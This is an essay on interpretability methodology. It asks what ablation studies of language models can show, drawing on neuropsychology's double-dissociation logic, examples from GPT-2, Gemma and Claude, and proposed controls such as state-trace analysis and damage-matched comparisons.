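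Tim Shallice, who had studied K.F., set out the problem with single dissociations in *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988). Two tasks may draw on the same resource, but one may need more of it. Any damage that reduces the resource will then make the more demanding task fail first. If choosing names takes nearly all of a model's capacity and recalling capitals takes little, a mild general impairment could produce Y's pattern, lowering accuracy on names from 90 to 45 per cent and on capitals only from 90 to 87, even if the model had no component specifically for names.

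A double dissociation rules out the explanation that both tasks depend on a single resource. Suppose each score depends only on how much of the resource survives an ablation, and neither score falls as more survives. If one ablation leaves a higher score on names than another does, it must have left more of the resource, so it can't leave a lower score on capitals. So if ablating Y gives 45 on names and 87 on capitals, and ablating another component gives 88 on names and 45 on capitals, the tasks do not depend on a single resource in this way.

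But Shallice also warned against concluding too much from a double dissociation. If two tasks rely on separate systems, damaging each system separately would produce a double dissociation, but that doesn't mean every double dissociation comes from separate systems.

### Double dissociations without a part for each task

In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), David Plaut showed that selective deficits can occur without separate components. He used a small neural network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings and had no separate parts for concrete and abstract words. Damaging the connections from spelling to meaning impaired its reading of abstract words more than concrete ones. Severe damage to a different set, the clean-up connections, impaired concrete words more.

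Clean-up connections pull a rough pattern of activity towards the nearest meaning the network has learned. The concrete words had several times as many features in their meanings as the abstract ones, so clean-up had more information to use. When damage further upstream distorted a word's meaning, clean-up could often restore the meaning of a concrete word but not an abstract one. Reading concrete words also relied more on clean-up, so losing it impaired them more. The upstream and clean-up connections both took part in reading both kinds of word, so it would be wrong to label the first the abstract-word part and the second the concrete-word part.

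Plaut also compared many lesions of the same size in the same place, each removing a different random selection of connections. The effects varied enough that he questioned conclusions drawn from single patients. Someone who ablates one head in one trained model has a similar problem, because a model from another training run might divide the task differently among its components.

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the lesion method on a machine whose workings engineers already understood. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers, and removed its roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time. After each removal they checked whether the chip could still start the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all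 three games. Removing any of the rest stopped one or two.

Removing some transistors stopped only *Donkey Kong*, and removing others stopped only *Space Invaders*. This is a very clean double dissociation. Yet the 6502 went on sale in 1975, before any of the games existed, and its transistors carry out simple operations such as adding binary digits. A transistor might matter to one game because only that game used a particular instruction during the simulated period. Jonas and Kording thought such a finding was unlikely to carry over to other games.

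Testing several games was useful here because it separated the 1,560 transistors that every game needed from the few that only one game needed. It did not show what those few transistors do, just as the howl of Gregory's radio does not show what the missing resistor did. The selective deficits were real, and a repair technician could have used them. They would mislead only someone who assumed that running *Donkey Kong* was a distinct function in the chip's design.

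Prompts about two people and an apple probably don't correspond to a natural division in how a language model works. Interpretability researchers choose such tasks because they are easy to score. A head that matters for names but not for capitals might perform an operation that, of the tasks tested, only the names task involves.

### Floors, ceilings and a misplaced hook

A selective deficit can also come from the measurement. Huang examined this by looking for heads in GPT-2 small that matter for copying. Each prompt listed four common words and then repeated the first three, and the model had to supply the fourth. The comparison task was to add two numbers between 1 and 20.

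An ablation can fail to isolate the intended component if the code zeroes values at the wrong point. Researchers change a network's values as it runs by attaching a hook, a small piece of code, at a chosen point. In GPT-2 small, the 12 heads in a layer each produce 64 numbers, and the model joins them into a list of 768. An output matrix then multiplies the list, mixing all 12 heads into every number that the layer adds to the residual stream. Zeroing a head's 64 numbers before the matrix removes that head, but zeroing 64 numbers after it removes only part of every head's contribution.

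Huang found the second version in existing, unaudited code and compared it with the correct one. Across the 144 heads, the correlation between the two sets of measured effects was 0.057, so measurements from the wrong hook were almost useless for judging the importance of the heads it was supposed to ablate. The two hooks' lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common. The same thing happened in DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads. Even a highly selective deficit from a misplaced hook would result from ablating an arbitrary slice of the residual stream, not the intended head.

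The choice of score can be just as misleading. GPT-2 small got 99.5 per cent of the copying prompts right and none of the sums. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so any ablation that damaged copying would appear to leave arithmetic intact. A researcher who measured only accuracy could therefore report a dissociation for any component that copying depends on, including a general-purpose one. Accuracy can also hide damage to copying, because the right word can become much less likely and still be the model's top prediction.

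Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer, which can fall from any starting point. Huang used half of the 200 copying prompts to choose the five heads whose individual ablation did the most damage, and the other half to measure their effects again. On the new prompts, ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts the right answer's probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 nats for random sets of five heads and 0.051 nats for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets had as large an average effect as the chosen five.

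There is therefore strong evidence that these heads matter for copying, but not that they matter *specifically* for copying. Ablating them affected copying more than arithmetic by an average of 0.139 nats, which implies that it lowered the log-probability of correct sums by about 0.27. Among the random sets, 7.8 per cent showed at least as large a difference (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to a single larger run with 500 prompts per task, whatever the outcome. In that run the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274, although ablating the heads still affected copying more than either control did.

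In DistilGPT2, by contrast, the five heads had an average effect of 0.586 nats on copying, 0.492 nats more than their effect on arithmetic, and almost no random set of heads matched this (p = 0.001). By the usual statistical standard, the heads are specific to copying.

That verdict also calls for caution, because DistilGPT2 got every sum wrong too. Its average log-probability for the right answer was −7.38 nats, equivalent to about 6 chances in 10,000. An ablation that leaves this number unchanged has preserved a small probability of the correct sum, not an ability to add. The same problem affects the negative result in GPT-2 small, where a drop from one tiny probability to another is weak evidence that the tasks share components. Log-probability can change even when accuracy is stuck at zero, but a convincing dissociation still requires a second task that the intact model can do.

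### Fourteen tasks without the J-space

A much broader comparison comes from researchers at Anthropic. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the directions in a model's activations that dispose it to say particular words. For each layer ℓ, they averaged how a small change in the residual stream h at one token would change the final layer's stream at that token and later ones:

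J = average of ∂h(final layer, token t′) / ∂h(layer ℓ, token t), for t′ ≥ t

The matrix was averaged over 1,000 prompts to reflect general dispositions rather than the demands of one text. Combining it with the matrix that turns the final stream into logits gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Only a few dozen of these directions are noticeably active at any moment. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that such a small set can express, and think it works like a shared workspace for reasoning.

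The J-space ablation removed the residual stream's component along the ten most active directions at each token, in each layer of a band. Words among the intact model's ten most likely next tokens were exempt, to avoid blocking the model from saying its answer. Widening the band made the ablation stronger.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the heavy version of the ablation reduced accuracy nearly to zero on questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Predictions of ordinary text changed much less at most positions. Gurnee and colleagues ran a control for both measures that removed random directions instead. They then tested the ablated model on fourteen tasks and compared it with the intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

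| Tasks | What the model has to produce | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions, odd one out | A choice between listed options | At or near normal, even under heavy ablation |
| Sentiment, grammatical acceptability | A label | At or near normal, even under heavy ablation |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | Words copied from the passage | At or near normal, even under heavy ablation |
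| Trivia (TriviaQA), analogies, multi-step facts | A short answer that the prompt does not list | Well below Haiku |
| Caesar cipher, translation, summaries, sonnets | New text | Well below Haiku |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), answered directly | A number | Less robust than with written steps |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), with written steps | A worked solution | Much more robust than answering directly |

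Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model can parse, classify and extract text without the J-space but can't assemble an abstract picture of the context and generate content from it.

The comparison with Haiku is some evidence against the explanation Shallice would give, that the impaired tasks were simply harder. If ablation just made Sonnet a weaker model, we would expect the damage to resemble the difference between Sonnet and a smaller model. Instead, the ablated Sonnet fell well below Haiku on seven tasks but kept almost all of its performance on five others. Wherever Haiku does worse than the intact Sonnet on those five, the ablated Sonnet outperforms it, which we would not expect if all the tasks depended on a single shared resource. This evidence is weaker than a proper double dissociation, though, because Haiku was trained separately and its strengths may differ for other reasons.

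Answer format is harder to rule out as an explanation. On all five spared tasks, the model can choose from a few options, give a label or copy from the prompt, while the seven tasks with large drops require it to produce something the prompt does not supply. MMLU and TriviaQA both test factual knowledge, but only MMLU, which is multiple-choice, was spared; TriviaQA requires an open-ended answer. OLMo-7B likewise kept much of its multiple-choice score after losing its super weights. The rule that exempts likely next tokens may also protect performance on tasks with a few fixed labels, since all the labels may be among the ten most likely tokens.

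The mathematics results count against the version of this objection in which the ablation mainly spoils long answers, because performance fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it gave only a number. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model that writes down the steps doesn't have to hold them in the J-space. Asking the TriviaQA questions with four options, and the MMLU questions with none, would show how much of the remaining pattern depends on format.

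The theory can also be adjusted somewhat to fit the results. Gurnee and colleagues call tasks the model can still do without the J-space "automatic", and suggest that the word could be defined that way. Under that definition, no experiment could find an automatic task that needs the J-space. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict whether the model will use the J-space for any given task.

### Changing the question instead of the information

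Gurnee and colleagues' best evidence against general damage comes from experiments that keep the information the same and change only what the model has to do with it. In one, Sonnet read a Spanish passage that never named its language, and they swapped the J-space directions for "Spanish" and "French" while the model read the question. When asked to name the language, Sonnet said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages.

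Another experiment used text broken into lines of about the same length. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed the model's answer about line length from 46 to 65. The model also answered "S" instead of "F" when asked for the first letter of the number. But it still broke the line in the usual place when it continued the text.

Difficulty would not explain these results. A general impairment might leave the model unable to count characters, but it wouldn't make the answer about 20 too high. Format is also a less plausible explanation, because free generation stayed intact while the short answer changed. The results show that the model uses these directions for some purposes and relies on other representations of the same facts for others. Because these are swaps rather than ablations, they don't prove that removing the whole J-space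 does equally limited damage.

One experiment comes close to a double dissociation. The model received a sentence that implied a concept. For France, the sentence described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model then had to name either that country or a different one. Ablating the direction for "France" in earlier layers hardly affected naming, but made the model about five times as likely to name the country it should have avoided. Ablating the same direction in later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction, which hurts naming and helps avoidance.

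The late result arises simply because the ablation makes a word harder to say. The early result is more interesting, because the model needed the direction to avoid a word but not to produce it. As a control, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed another concept of the same category with a change of equal size, which had a smaller effect on avoidance. The intact model handled all 63 test items well under both instructions, so floor effects were not a problem under either.

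A test of story-writing doesn't show that the heavier ablation used in the fourteen tasks left general writing ability intact. In that test, ablating the J-space made stories only slightly worse, but it greatly reduced the language of feeling and experience when the model described its own or other people's inner lives. Other changes of matched size left that language near its usual level. However, this ablation covered only the first third of the layers where the J-space is active, and Gurnee and colleagues report that ablating more directions or later layers tended to make responses incoherent.

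### An error that the hypothesis predicts

The swaps are persuasive because each produced a specific wrong answer that the researchers could predict. An ablation can also produce a predictable wrong answer. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models examples of sums that were one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", and then asked for 3+3. With 16 examples, Gemma-2 9B, an open model from Google, gave the shifted answer, 7, in 86 per cent of cases.

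Tracing which heads affected the answer led to a two-step hypothesis. First, some heads detect that the answer in each example differs from the sum the model predicted. Then six later heads, which attend to the answers in the examples, pass on an instruction to add one to the new sum. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still add correctly without these six heads but no longer add the extra one.

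When Ye and colleagues replaced the six heads' outputs, the model's accuracy on the shifted sums fell from 86 per cent to zero, and it gave the ordinary sum 100 per cent of the time. Replacing six random heads made little difference to either score. General damage to the model's arithmetic would have produced a scatter of wrong numbers instead of correct ordinary sums.

The result still has another possible explanation. The model falls back on ordinary addition if it fails to learn the unusual rule from its examples. With four examples, the intact model gave the shifted answer only 33 per cent of the time, and it probably gave the ordinary sum in many of the other cases. So the six heads might help the model learn any unusual rule, without carrying information about this particular one. The replacement values are another reason for doubt, because they came from the same heads on prompts with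 ordinary sums and may have caused later layers to add normally.

A further experiment helps to decide between the explanations. Ye and colleagues took prompts with no shift in them, such as "2=2" followed by "3=", and added the heads' outputs from the shifted task to the residual stream. The heads had different effects: one raised the logit of the input plus one, another raised the logits of all digits above the input, and another lowered the logit of the input itself. Adding the outputs of the six heads and three weaker ones together reproduced the add-one rule, which a general aid to learning from examples would not do.

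Even so, the heads are not specific to off-by-one addition. Ye and colleagues found the same mechanism in multiple-choice questions with shifted answers, in a Caesar cipher and in addition in base 8. If they had tested only ordinary addition for comparison, the heads would have looked highly specific, because ordinary addition doesn't use them. The selective deficit was useful because it tested a prediction about which part of the task would survive, but it did not show how many other tasks include the part that failed.

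### Matching the overall damage

Few ablations produce such a recognisable error. More often the model just gets worse, and a researcher has to find out whether performance on a task fell more than the general decline would explain. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, faced an extreme case of this problem. They used language models to predict brain activity in 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in a scanner, each in their native English, Chinese or French. They then zeroed small sets of weights to see which ones the predictions depended on.

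Zeroing the top 1 per cent of weights that mattered across all three languages reduced the average correlation between predicted and recorded brain activity by 60 per cent. It also ruined the models' ability to process language. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity on ordinary text rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. The researchers also ran random ablation as a control, and it did less harm to the predictions. They concede that this does not fully rule out that the predictions got worse because the models could no longer process language.

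Zeroing weights that mattered mainly for one language did much less general damage. Each of these lesions weakened predictions most for native speakers of the matching language. The English and French lesions affected predictions for each other's speakers more than predictions for Chinese speakers. This resembles Teuber's pattern, because the lesions for different languages act as controls for one another, and a single scale of difficulty would not easily produce it. The result is still compatible with Cui and colleagues' interpretation that the system is largely shared and some weights merely count for more in one language.

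For the lesion that wrecked the models, they propose two better controls but ran neither. One varies the size of the lesion. The other compares lesions that remove different weights but do equal damage to overall performance. Both controls apply to almost any ablation.

To vary the dose for a single head, a researcher can replace its output gradually:

output = (1 − α) × normal value + α × replacement value

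She ablates the head in steps, from α = 0 (intact) to α = 1 (completely ablated), and plots the names score against the capitals score at each step. Then she does the same for a different component. If both sets of points fall on one curve, a single resource could explain all the results, with names merely the harder task. But suppose that when names has fallen to 70 per cent, capitals is at 89 per cent in one series and 72 per cent in the other. Under Shallice's assumption, one curve can't pass through both points, so the two ablations must differ in kind as well as in severity. This method, which psychologists call state-trace analysis, requires less than a full double dissociation because neither ablation has to spare a task completely.

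A control matched on overall performance compares the ablated model with one that is equally damaged overall. If ablating a head lowers the score on names from 90 to 45 per cent and raises perplexity on ordinary text from 10 to 14, the researcher goes back to the intact model and removes random heads until perplexity again reaches 14. If the score on names is then about 50, general damage accounts for most of the original drop. If it is 85, ablating the original head harmed names far more than general damage would explain. Neither the usual random control nor Li and Subramani's specificity gap equalises overall damage.

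Average perplexity can miss the loss of a particular skill, so it is safer to match on several measures, including some tasks that are as hard as the target task and have the same kind of answer.

The J-space experiments could use this control fairly directly. Their random-direction and equal-size controls match the method of the intervention or the size of the change, but not the harm to the model. Someone could remove random directions until the model's predictions of ordinary text changed as much as they do when the J-space is removed, and then run all fourteen tasks. If trivia and translation scores collapsed again while MMLU held steady, the pattern would be a general effect of damaging the model. If removing random directions hurt both groups of tasks about equally, or hardly hurt either, there would be a much stronger case that the J-space has a special role in the impaired tasks.
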